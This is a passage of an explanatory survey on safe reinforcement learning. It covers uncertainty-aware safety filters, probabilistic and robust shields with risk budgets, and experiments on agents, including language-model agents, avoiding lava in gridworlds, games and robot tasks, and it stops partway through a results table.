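Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In one, a cart had to carry a balanced pole almost to the end of a track without dropping it or running off the track. In the other, a two-legged robot had to walk while keeping its body within set limits on height and tilt. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of the three comparison methods. On the cart task, it had at most one failure per run. It earned more reward than the two other safety methods on the cart task, and about as much as the better of them on the walking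 task. The third comparison method, Infoprop without a safety mechanism, earned the most on both tasks.

These counts leave out failures during the initial data collection. The first model needed 30,000 steps of data for the cart and four million for the walker, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. The rival safety methods had equally long practice periods in which failures weren't counted. A designer who already has such data could use it instead, but an agent that must not fail even once can't collect it by trial and error.

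Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the models were accurate inside the certain region. For five successive models from one cart run, they compared predictions with the true next state across a grid of positions, angles and speeds. Every tested prediction inside the region had an error below 0.01. But the models were also accurate in a considerably larger area outside it, so some of the filter's refusals were probably unnecessary. On the walking task, the reward soon stopped improving, which they took as a sign that the region grows too slowly when the state has many dimensions.

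A region where the model is certain can still be full of lava, so the filter has to avoid known failures as well as uncertainty. In *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a simulated robot had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it could observe only partly. Its planner looked ten steps ahead and minimised the robot's distance to the goal plus a penalty for ensemble disagreement. Without the penalty, 26% of episodes ended in a collision. The heaviest penalty raised this to 34%, because the planner chose predictable routes that often ran close to obstacles. Penalising predicted closeness to an obstacle instead reduced collisions to 1%. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better in fully observable environments with smooth dynamics, but a planner could still treat predictable routes as safe there.

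### How far ahead should the agent look?

An agent with a short horizon misses hazards beyond it. If a longer strip of ice carried the agent through three cells before dropping it into the lava, the agent would step onto the ice if it checked three moves ahead, but not if it checked four. A long horizon includes such hazards, but the later predictions may be so poor that they place lava in safe cells or omit real lava. The agent then refuses safe paths and accepts unsafe ones almost at random.

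How far ahead the agent must look depends on the environment, and its model may not be accurate that far ahead. Thomas and colleagues want a horizon longer than the time between an irrecoverable state and the harm that follows, but they usually don't know that time. They tried horizons of five and ten steps, and ten worked slightly better. Dyna-SAuR doesn't fully avoid the problem either. It counts leaving the certain region as a failure, but when many small uncertainties add up along a path, it stops the simulation with no penalty for whatever might have come next.

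A short horizon is enough if every simulated path must end somewhere the agent can stay safe indefinitely, such as the top row of the icy grid. Before moving right along the middle row, the agent checks that it could then return to the top row. It allows a move into an ordinary cell, but declines to enter the icy cell because it couldn't return from there. The agent needs to simulate only two moves for this check, however long the whole route is.

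*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for neural-network models. Its filter, UPSi, calculates a set of states the agent could reach at each future step. These sets grow as uncertainty accumulates. UPSi accepts an action only if it can find a continuation in which every set stays within the safe and certain region and the last one lies inside a known safe area. If it can't, it changes the action as little as necessary. The strict version accounts for every outcome, however improbable. On the dry floor, it would decline the short route because of the 1% chance of slipping, even though the route is within the tolerance.

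The calculation also requires limits on the environment's randomness and on how sharply its behaviour changes from one state to the next, and designers often don't know these limits. For the main experiments, the researchers replaced this calculation with a simpler estimate that ignores outcomes below a chosen probability. On a simulated pendulum, cart and drone, UPSi earned about as much reward as agents without a filter and had fewer safety violations than an earlier filter that didn't check the model's certainty. But with the simplifications, the formal guarantee no longer held, and finding an acceptable continuation was still slow.

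## Can safety be guaranteed with a model learned from data?

Formal guarantees are easier to obtain in small grids than with neural-network models like UPSi's, because a computer can examine every action in every cell. Researchers have proved that agents in such grids can keep their probability of harm within a set limit, even if they have to learn the transition probabilities from data. These agents use a shield, which blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety requirement.

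### Shields for a known environment

The classical shield uses a model of the environment and a list of harmful states, and it allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of avoiding those states afterwards. In the fifteen-cell grid, it forbids moving to the right above the lava on either floor, because even at a slip rate of 1% the agent could end up in the lava. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that this shield never interferes with an agent that already avoids all risk. However, it blocks most actions in environments where most of them carry some tiny risk.

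A shield with a 10% tolerance has to calculate probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with the lowest harm probability the agent can achieve from each state, β(s). It equals 1 if s is harmful. Otherwise,

β(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

The sum averages the harm probabilities of the possible next states, and the minimum means the agent picks the safest action. In the fifteen-cell grid, β is zero everywhere outside the lava, because the agent can always climb to the top row. β is 1 on the patch of ice that slopes into the lava.

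These values don't limit the risk of a whole path. A shield that judges each move separately would allow the whole short route at a slip rate of 5%, although the total risk is 14.3%. Heck and colleagues found the same problem in a larger task, a power-management simulation, where a reward-seeking agent with such a shield failed 47.9% of the time even with a tolerance of 1%.

The 2025 shield prevents this with a violation budget, the probability of harm the agent is still allowed. The budget starts at the tolerance. With each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every state that might come next. No state may receive less than its β, and the average of the new budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, may not exceed the current budget. Lava has a β of 1, so its budget is always 1. If the current budget is y and the slip rate is p, the agent has at most (y − p)/(1 − p) left after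 a move without a slip.

| Slip rate | Budget at the start | After one risky move | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 0.3% | Not allowed |

At a slip rate of 5%, the agent can take two of the three risks and must then climb. That makes the trip as long as the safe route, so an agent that plans ahead will climb at the start.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every agent that obeys this shield stays within the tolerance, including during training, and that the best policy under the shield earns as much as the best safe policy without it. One test used a 20-by-20 grid with a bridge over lava, a 4% chance of moving in a random direction and a tolerance of 1%. Without a shield, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, headed straight for the goal. With the shield, PPO took longer to learn but found the bridge and earned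 almost the full reward. Two standard methods that penalise or limit the average number of violations learned to stay within the tolerance but earned less.

The agent has to declare how it will divide its budget. Suppose the agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each with a shortcut that always causes harm, and the tolerance is 50%. An agent that would take the shortcut only in the left room is safe, and so is one that would take it only in the right room. A shield that receives only the agent's actions so far has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. If the shield allows both shortcuts, an agent that would take the shortcut in either room always comes to harm, but if it blocks one, it interferes with a safe agent.

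Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that, for any tolerance between 0 and 1, no shield that uses only past choices can both guarantee safety and never interfere with a safe agent. With a budget, the agent sets the amount for each room before entering one, for instance 100% for the left room and 0% for the right.

Their own shields need no declared budget but sometimes interfere needlessly. A program goes through a log of the agent's choices and allows each one only if the most dangerous behaviour then permitted stays within the tolerance. One test used a slippery 5-by-3 grid, where a reward-seeking agent without a shield fell into a pit 12.5% of the time. At a tolerance of 10%, the classical shield allowed 2% of this agent's choices and the new shields about 20%. At a tolerance of 20%, the new shields allowed at least 94%, but at 5% they allowed no more than the classical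 one.

### When the shield relies on an estimate

All these shields need the true transition probabilities. A designer who doesn't know them could give the shield the observed frequency of each outcome instead. The guarantee then covers the estimated environment, which may be safer than the real one.

Suppose the true slip rate is 10%, so that the short route has a 27% harm probability, and the agent makes 30 test moves along the top row. If it slips once, the estimated slip rate is 3.3% and the estimated harm probability is 9.7%, so the shield allows the short route. At the true slip rate, the agent slips at most once in 30 moves 18% of the time, and in those cases the shield would allow a route almost three times as dangerous as the tolerance permits. This would happen even though the shield's calculations were correct. The budget would not prevent it, because the agent would subtract too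 little for each move.

### Planning against an adversary

The remedy is to give the shield every probability that is plausible given the data. In a robust Markov decision process, each action in each state has a set of possible transition probability distributions instead of a single one. An interval Markov decision process defines this set with a lower and an upper limit for each probability. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) treats such a process as a family of ordinary Markov decision processes and looks for a controller that allows as many actions as possible while meeting the requirement in all of them.

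Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe planning in such an environment as a game. The agent picks an action, and an imagined adversary then picks the worst probabilities in the set. The harm probability is still 1 in a harmful state. In any other state, the calculation, called the robust Bellman operator, gives

β(s) = minimum over actions a of [maximum over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′)].

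Here P(s, a) is the set of plausible transition probabilities and μ is one member of it. The sum is the average harm probability after the move if μ is correct. The adversary chooses μ to maximize this average, and the agent chooses the action that minimizes that maximum. Because the adversary may choose a different μ at every step, the resulting harm probability can be higher than it would be on any single floor. This makes no difference for the short route, because the highest slip rate is the worst one above every lava cell.

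To find the risk of a particular route, the agent works backwards from the end, using the route's own moves instead of the safest action at each step. After 20 moves without a slip, the 95% upper bound on the slip rate is still 13.9%, so the worst-case probability of harm from the last risky move is also 13.9%. Before the second of the three risky moves, it is 13.9% + 86.1% × 13.9% = 25.9%, and before the first it is 36%.

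The robust shield applies the same budget rule as the 2025 shield, but calculates the average using the worst probabilities in the set. If an agent has a budget of 10% and its slip rate could be 13.9%, even one risky move could exceed the budget, so the shield forbids the agent to take the short route every time.

### Taking the short route 28% of the time

The shield allows the agent to choose at random. If the agent takes the short route with probability q and the long route otherwise, its worst-case probability of harm is q × 36%, which stays within 10% as long as q is at most about 28%.

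Such gambling is often the best way to use a budget. The appendix to *Robust Shielding* proves that, in a finite environment where later rewards count as much as earlier ones, some optimal safe policy starts by picking at random between at most two fixed rules. Here those rules would be "take the short route" and "take the long route".

Choosing the route at random lowers the average risk per trip but doesn't make the short route any safer. If the slip rate really is 13.9%, an agent that starts a thousand episodes this way takes the short route about 280 times and falls into the lava about 100 times. That satisfies a designer who cares only about the total. But on each of those 280 trips, the agent knowingly chose a route that might have a 36% harm probability, which counts as a missed hazard by the standard used for paths in the fifteen-cell grid.

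The benefit is also small. The agent saves two moves on 28% of its trips, or about half a move per trip, and may face a 10% chance of harm as a result. A designer could reasonably forbid random choices between routes when the riskier route exceeds the tolerance by itself. The agent would then have to take the long route until it had made enough test moves to show that the short one was safe. Even without random choices, the tolerance applies to only one episode at a time, so an agent that uses its full 10% in each of ten episodes has a 65% chance of coming to harm at least once.

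### How many moves the guarantee needs

The shield always allows the short route after 86 moves without a slip, because the count-based bound then puts the route's risk within the tolerance. The figure of 86 assumes a one-sided bound and the same slip rate for every rightward move.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate a separate interval for every transition with the Clopper-Pearson method, which extends the count-based bound to records that contain some slips. It sets a lower as well as an upper limit, so the designer has to divide the permitted 5% error between them. That raises the requirement from 86 clean moves to 106. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but gives wider intervals:

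margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of observations and δ the permitted chance of error. If the estimated slip rate is zero and δ is 0.05, the agent needs 1,549 moves before the margin is small enough. The choice of formula alone thus multiplies the amount of data by about fifteen.

A more cautious designer would allow each of the three risky cells to have its own slip rate. All three bounds must then hold at once, so the designer divides the 5% error by three. With the one-sided bound, the agent needs 117 slip-free moves from each cell, or 351 in total.

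The agent needs even more data if it doesn't know which outcomes are possible. A transition that has never occurred may just be rare, and no amount of data can exclude it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a minimum probability for every transition that exists. Once the agent can conclude that the outcomes it has seen have a combined probability of more than 1 minus this minimum, it can rule out any others. The fifteen-cell grid has up to 900 conceivable transitions (15 cells, four actions and 15 destinations). With a minimum of 1% and an overall confidence of 95% across all of these transitions, the agent would need 1,044 identical outcomes of one action in one cell to conclude that nothing else can happen there.

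General theorems can demand far more. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train one policy for the task and another as a backup. Their shield allows an action only if the backup policy could then keep the risk below a limit for that step. With a learned model, their guarantee requires a number of visits to each state-action pair that grows in proportion to

(H/ε)² × |S| × ln(|A||S|/δ),

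where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε the error allowed in the calculated risk, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. Suppose the agent looks six moves ahead and divides the 10% tolerance evenly among them. If the formula's unspecified constant is 1, it needs about 14 million visits per pair. The formula has to cover every environment of that size, so it can't exploit the fact that only one slip rate is in doubt.

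Dividing the tolerance evenly is also wasteful. Each of the six moves gets a limit of 1.7%, so the shield would block the short route at a known slip rate of 3%, even though the route's total probability of harm is only 8.7%. Goodall and Belardinelli also consider even division too conservative and describe a rule that carries unused risk forward.

Even so, simple rules can work better in practice. When both methods knew the true probabilities, their agent earned higher returns than one with the 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues in all four environments they tried. In a grid with a bridge over lava, their agent's average return was 1.00, compared with 0.93 for the other. They attribute their agent's advantage to the many ways of dividing a budget, which make learning harder.

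### What "sound" and "optimal" mean

*Robust Shielding* proves that its shield is sound and, under certain conditions, optimal. Soundness means that every policy that follows the shield keeps the harm probability within the tolerance, whichever probabilities the adversary picks from the learned sets. If those sets contain the true probabilities, the policy is also safe in the real environment. At a 95% confidence level, the sampling procedure produces sets that contain the true probabilities at least 95% of the time.

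That leaves up to 5% of cases in which the shield provides no guarantee. If many robots each learn their own sets and reach the full 10% tolerance for harm, the overall probability of harm could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%. A designer who wants an overall limit of 10% has to account for both the chance that the sets are wrong and the tolerated chance of harm, for example by using 99% confidence and a tolerance of 9%.

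A shield is optimal if, for every policy that is safe under all the plausible probabilities, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward. This result is exact if the shield uses the exact β and approximate if it uses a slightly higher estimate. In both cases, the shield is optimal only relative to the learned sets of plausible probabilities. For example, after 20 moves without a slip on a dry floor, an optimal shield still keeps the agent off a perfectly safe short route at least 72% of the time, because the data haven't yet ruled out a slippery floor.

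Another theorem bounds the reward the agent loses because the sets are still wide. In one version, the bound depends on how long an episode could last, and the paper's general formula for that length gives more than 10³⁰ steps for fifteen cells and a smallest probability of 1%. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as the sets narrow, but not how much data is enough.

### Robust shields against point estimates

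Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields: one with the true probabilities, one with observed frequencies, and two robust shields, of which only one knew in advance which transitions were possible. They used two versions each of three environments:

- In a media-streaming task, the agent had to keep a data buffer from running empty without using its fast setting too often.
- In a 15-by-15 grid, it had to reach coloured goals without stepping on bombs, and one move in ten went astray.
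- In a version of Pacman, it collected coins while avoiding a ghost.

The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and set the overall confidence at 95%. The shield that used observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when it had a small or moderate number of samples. In the ordinary Pacman game, for example, it earned high rewards but exceeded the permitted 5% probability of harm. The robust shields met the limit wherever the researchers could build them. With small samples, they were much safer than required but earned less. With large samples, they came close to the shield that knew the true probabilities.

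In the slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples produced sets so wide that no policy could meet the requirement in the worst case, so there was no robust shield to test.

These results agree with the theory, but they are a weak test of it. Each evaluation of safety used 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs. Fifteen episodes without harm would be compatible with a harm probability of 18%. Four of the six environments also had a tolerance of 50%, far higher than most designers would accept. The experiments are more informative about the shield that uses observed frequencies, because a few failures are enough to show that it has no guarantee. The evidence that the robust shields are safe comes mainly from the proof.

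The tested agents also had less freedom than the theorem allows. The program added the same margin to β for every possible next state, rather than letting the agents divide the budget as they liked.

### Old records and shields that change

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator to sample every action in every state. Galesloot and colleagues instead build their shield from a fixed set of records left by an earlier policy. They assume the designer knows which states are harmful, which are goals and which transitions are possible. The shield allows an action if, even with the worst probabilities in the intervals, the agent could still reach a goal safely with high enough probability. It doesn't keep a risk budget, so risks can add up along a path.

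The researchers used an 8-by-8 version of *Frozen Lake*, where they collected records and trained a new policy 1,000 times for each amount of data. With few records, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies reached the goal, but the shielded ones avoided the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions. With more records, the shielded policies both avoided the holes and reached the goal. In a larger Pacman maze, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs for every amount of data.

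An agent has to do something, so when no action was safe enough, the shield allowed the least dangerous one and any others almost as safe. But the guarantee assumes that at least one action is always safe enough.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that updates the shield while the agent learns. The method requires advance knowledge of all the states, which of them are safe, and where each action could lead. It doesn't require the probabilities or a simulator that can start from any state. By default, it recalculates the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield is meant to keep the probability of harm over the next 100 steps at or below 5%, but like the shield of Galesloot and colleagues, it doesn't account for past risk.

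The default way of calculating the intervals has no statistical guarantee. The researchers also tried intervals with a guarantee, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. The agent picks an action at random on 5% of its steps, ignoring the shield. When the shield covered these random actions too, the agent stopped exploring after finding one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better ones.

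The shield made the largest difference where the most rewarding behaviour was very dangerous. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more profitable one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. Under the final policy, the agent came to harm in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the default shield. With a look-ahead of only 75 steps, the shield had no effect. In another environment, where checkpoints lay close to a gravity well, the shield reduced harmful episodes from 99.2% to about 4% but also cut the average reward from 30 to 8. In an aircraft task, the agent still came to harm in 8.3% of episodes under the final policy, above the 5% target.

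### What the proofs assume

All these methods start from a list of harmful states. If the designer hasn't labelled the red cells as lava, the shield assigns them a harm probability of zero and lets the agent cross them. Its proof remains valid because the agent never enters a cell on the list. Shields therefore handle uncertainty about where an action leads, but not about whether a cell is harmful.

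The calculations also need a manageable number of states. In the Pacman game used for *Robust Shielding*, the coins alone can form up to 268 million patterns for each position of Pacman and the ghost. *Robust Shielding* leaves the coins out of the shield's model because they don't affect safety, which reduces the model to 4,624 states. The designer has to know which details can safely be left out. If the designer mistook wet patches on a floor for decoration and left them out, the shield would treat wet and dry cells as the same.

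The samples must come from the same dynamics that the agent will face. If the agent makes 86 moves without slipping and someone then mops the floor, the shield will still allow the short route. A designer can avoid relying on the top row by testing the three risky cells directly, but each of the 351 test moves could end in the lava. Even on a dry floor, the agent would fall in three or four times on average, with only a 3% chance of finishing without a slip. Using existing records avoids this danger, but they may contain few moves along the edge of the lava.

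## Do neural-network agents stay out of the lava, and do the methods work beyond small grids?

When an environment has too many states for a shield to list, the agent has to rely on a neural network. Proofs rarely cover a network's behavior in situations outside its training, so researchers train an agent in some environments, move it to new ones and count how often it comes to harm.

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2019), tests whether an agent trained in a simulator avoids lava in layouts it has never seen. The agent can fall into the lava any number of times during training, but it gets only one attempt at each new layout and doesn't learn from the result.

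Each grid has 5 by 5 cells, including walls, one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering the lava, and either event ends the episode. After 50 steps, the episode ends with no points. Only the layout changes between grids, so moves and rewards work the same way in all of them.

The grids come in two versions. In the fully visible version, the agent sees the whole map. In the partly hidden version, it has a 3-by-3 view and uncovers the rest of the map as it moves, so it may have to search for the goal.

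### Nine networks and a danger classifier

The basic agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the colours of the map as input and outputs a Q-value for each move. A Q-value estimates the total reward the agent will get if it makes that move and then acts as well as it can. The agent makes the move with the highest Q-value. It has no model of where moves lead, so it can't simulate a path before taking it.

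Kenton and colleagues compared this agent with several modified ones. Their ensemble agent averages the Q-values of nine DQNs for each move and picks the move with the highest average.

Another agent has a single DQN and a danger classifier, a second network that can block moves. During training, a program records each move, the state in which the agent made it, and whether the agent ended up in the lava. The classifier learns from these records to predict the probability that a move is catastrophic. In a new layout, the classifier first checks the move the DQN rates highest. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, the classifier blocks that move and checks the next highest. If it blocks every move, the episode ends. A further agent combines the classifier with the ensemble.

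The paper illustrates both methods with a fully visible grid in which a step to the left leads into the lava. One of the nine networks gives that step its highest Q-value, so an agent using only that network would have walked into the lava. Another move has the highest average across the nine networks, and the classifier, with a threshold of 50%, would also have blocked the step. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, explains in its summary that averaging makes it less likely that one unusually high value decides the move. If eight networks valued the fatal step at −0.9 and the ninth valued it at +0.8, the average would be −0.71, and the agent would prefer any move with a higher average.

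The ensemble uses only this average, not how much the networks disagree. If five of the nine made the same mistake, the average would be +0.04. The agent might then step into the lava, even though four networks predicted the result correctly. An agent that acted on the lowest of the nine values would decline the step.

### Results on new layouts

Agents that performed perfectly on their training layouts still walked into lava on new ones. The plain DQN did so even after training on 1,000 layouts.

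Seeing the whole grid helped the agents solve more of the new layouts, but they entered the lava about as often as when part of the grid was hidden. This is probably because even a 3-by-3 view shows the lava before the agent steps into it. If so, the agents entered the lava because of how their networks responded to lava they could see.

In the partly hidden grids, most of the modified agents entered the lava less often than the plain DQN, even when they had trained on very few layouts. No agent solved every new layout, and when agents failed, they often entered the lava instead of harmlessly timing out.

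With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with the classifier entered the lava less often than the plain DQN but also solved fewer of the partly hidden grids. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the classifier blocked safe moves, which ended some episodes early. OATML's more favourable summary describes the modifications as reducing catastrophes without lowering the share of grids solved, but the classifier's results above 100 layouts are an exception.

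The classifier has to learn from accidents, so it suits designers who have a simulator where accidents do no real harm. It also blocks only moves that lead to harm immediately. That is enough in these grids, because each move either puts the agent in the lava at once or leaves it able to avoid the lava.

### Lava at the end of a jump

In the computer game CoinRun, the player starts on the left of a level and has to reach a coin on the right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always make new ones for testing. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava. The agent received 64-by-64-pixel images and chose among six actions, such as walking right or jumping left.

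Groups of five agents trained on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Each group then acted as a single combined agent, choosing actions either by majority vote or by averaging its members' preferences for each action. On new levels, the combined agents fell into the lava about as often as a single agent did, though slightly less often when they had trained on only 10 levels. Agents that used dropout did worse than an ordinary single agent.

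The researchers suspect that the timing of the harm explains the difference from the grids. A jump in CoinRun can last about five steps, and the agent can't change course in the air. An agent above a lava pit may therefore be in an irrecoverable state, like the agent on the sloping ice, and its mistake was the jump it made several steps before. To avoid that mistake in a new level, the agent has to recognise from the image where a jump will end.

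OATML suspects that averaging also causes harm. A combined agent chooses each action separately, so its successive actions may not fit together. For example, one agent might clear a pit by jumping early and another by jumping late, but a vote among several such agents might produce a jump at a moment none of them would have chosen. This matters less in a grid, where each move is complete in itself and the agent has no momentum.

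Although the ensemble didn't reduce accidents, it helped to predict them. Each of the five agents estimates the value of the current state, meaning the total reward it expects from there. The researchers combined these estimates into a single score,

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. They used this score to predict whether the agent was about to fall into the lava, and tested it on one episode in each of 1,000 new levels. With 10 training levels and a warning time of one step, a score that included σ predicted accidents better than one that used only the mean. The spread of the estimates helped less when the researchers tried to predict accidents ten steps ahead or trained the agents on more levels. Predictions over ten steps were also much worse in general.

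The researchers suggest that an agent could use such a warning to ask a person to step in. But the warning worked best one step before the agent landed in the lava, when the agent was usually already in the air and could no longer avoid it. A person with the same controls couldn't avoid it either, so a warning that late would help only if someone could stop the game or catch the player.

### Limiting harm over a whole trip

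Another way to deal with delayed harm is to limit the total harm over a trip. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, tried this in navigation tasks based on DeepMind's safety gridworlds. Their agent crosses a grid full of obstacles and moves in a random direction 5% of the time. It can pass through obstacles, but the designer sets a limit, d₀, on the expected number of hits per trip.

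The method uses a Lyapunov function, L, which gives each state x an allowance for future hits. The allowance at the start may not exceed d₀. In every state, the agent's policy has to satisfy

expected hits on this move + expected allowance in the next state ≤ L(x).

Each expected hit must therefore come out of the allowance, so the expected number of hits over a whole trip can't exceed the starting allowance, d₀. This resembles the violation budget of a probabilistic shield, except that it limits the average number of hits instead of the probability of harm. In this study, neural networks estimate the allowances, so the limit is only as reliable as those estimates.

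Jeddi and colleagues added a memory of earlier observations and an ensemble that predicts the probability of breaking the limit. The agent explores by picking the actions with the lowest weighted sum of the predictions' mean and standard deviation. They call this rule risk-averse but give the standard deviation a weight of −2,000, which, taken literally, makes the agent prefer actions whose safety is uncertain. They say too much aversion to uncertainty would discourage exploration, and they rely on the Lyapunov method to keep the agent safe.

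In grids with fixed obstacles, the agent stayed within its limit from the first episodes of training, while an earlier Lyapunov method did so only towards the end. The new agent also hit fewer obstacles at every obstacle density. Two methods that use an adjustable penalty for hits often broke the limit during training. The results were similar in a partly visible 16-by-16 grid with eight moving obstacles.

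These comparisons don't show how much the uncertainty estimates helped, because the earlier Lyapunov method lacked both the ensemble and the memory. Jeddi and colleagues attribute the higher rewards mainly to the memory, and the fewer hits to the rule for choosing actions. Their definition of safety is also looser than the one for lava, since with d₀ = 5 an agent that hits five obstacles on every trip counts as safe.

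### Language models that miscount the columns

An agent based on a large language model doesn't have to fall into lava to learn that it is dangerous, because its training text already contains that information. In a June 2026 study, Çağatan and Zhao tested four such models on DeepMind's safety gridworlds. At each step, the model received its most recent moves and observations and the current grid as text, with A marking its position and L marking lava. The prompt listed the four possible moves but left out the goal, the rewards and the dangers. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

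The table gives their average scores. The best possible score is around 40 on the lava task and 45 on the island task.

| Model | Lava: average score | Lava: estimated success rate | Island: average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 22% | 43.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 23% | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | 2% | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 52% | 45.5 |

The success rates are estimates from the average scores. An episode that reaches the goal scores about 40, and one that ends in the lava scores about −56.5, so the share of successes is roughly (average score + 56.5) ÷ 96.5. An episode that ran out of time would score −50, which is close to the lava score, so a few timeouts would hardly change the estimates. However, the averages don't show exactly how many failures ended in the lava.

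Two of GPT-5-mini's episodes show what went wrong. In one, it moved down below the row of lava, went right until it had passed the last lava cell, then moved up and reached the goal in ten steps. In the other, it took the same kind of route but miscounted its column. It wrote that it was under the gap to the right of the lava when it was still under a lava cell, and it moved up into the lava.

The models generally identified the symbols correctly, including L for lava. GPT-5-mini was given the whole grid and identified the hazard, but it got its own position wrong. A safety check that relied on a language model's reported position would fail because of the same error.

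Unlike the agents DeepMind tested, the four models had no training layout, so their low scores reflect poor navigation rather than repetition of a route learned in training. All four date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, they averaged between −52 and −60 on the lava task. Training raised the scores at every size, and the researchers call this task their clearest success.

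On the island, the same training taught the models with up to 7 billion parameters to walk into the water. They treated water as the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. Every step subtracts a point, so walking into the water early also scored better than wandering for a long time, and the training reinforced the mistake. The largest model learned to reach the real goal in one run, but did not do so reliably in others.

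### Robots that avoid what they can't predict

A robot with a camera faces delayed harm too, and its designer can't list all the robot's possible states or mark every harmful one. In the block-stacking game Jenga, for example, a designer can label recordings in which the tower falls, but the recordings won't show every way it could fall.

Such a robot often uses a world model that compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after an action. The compression can discard information that matters for safety. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that predicts reward may represent two situations identically even though they differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. It concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe.

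Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of a world model failing to predict a hazard. They trained the model on recorded images of a simulated car, none of which showed the car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. A novelty check on that image would not flag it, because the safe place is familiar. Their safety filter, UNISafe, therefore measures how uncertain the model is about the step from one state to the next.

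To do this, an ensemble predicts the next state, and each member gives a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The uncertainty u is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Like the formula for splitting the variance, this removes the part that comes from chance and leaves the epistemic part.

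The filter then treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. A classifier trained on labelled recordings gives each state a safety margin, which is negative if the robot has failed. UNISafe replaces this margin with

m = the smaller of (classifier's margin) and κ(ε − u),

where ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative in a known failure and also after any step the model can't predict well enough. To account for delayed harm, the filter calculates a value for each state, which apart from a discount factor used in training is

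V(s) = the smaller of m(s) and the highest V the robot can reach with its next action.

V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the robot can't avoid failing or entering unfamiliar territory, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks its V. If V is too low, the filter replaces the action with the safest one it has learned. Dyna-SAuR, a filter by Eisele and colleagues, also counts leaving the region of certainty as a failure. It collects new data as it learns, whereas UNISafe has to work from camera images in a fixed set of recordings.

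Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε with conformal prediction, using recordings they had kept out of training (30 for the Jenga robot). For each recording, they found the level that 90% of its uncertainty values stayed below. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as ε. If a new run comes from the same source as the recordings, there is at least a 90% chance that no more than a tenth of its steps will exceed the threshold. This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of unfamiliar hazards the filter misses.

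### How well the filter worked

Researchers can calculate exactly which states are safe in a simulation of the car. Seo and colleagues first trained the filter on 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden area. The filter classed 5% of the unsafe states as safe and 7% of the safe states as unsafe. With a threshold 0.3 higher, it classed 56% of the unsafe states as safe.

In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the data included 50 random drives, a few of which ended in a collision. From 181 difficult starting points, where the car was heading towards the obstacle, it stayed safe 82% of the time with UNISafe and 63% with a filter that considered only known failures. Over about 10,000 starting points, most of them easier, it stayed safe 97% of the time with UNISafe and 98% with the other filter. The two filters classified states equally well when the data included 500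 random drives instead of 50, so accounting for uncertainty helped most when examples of failure were scarce.

The car could also drive off the edge of the mapped area into space that was safe but unfamiliar. The researchers kept the filter from treating this space as dangerous by tracking the car's true position and switching off the uncertainty penalty outside the map. A robot in an unknown building would not have this information to help it tell unfamiliar but safe places from dangerous ones.

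In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers ran it from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
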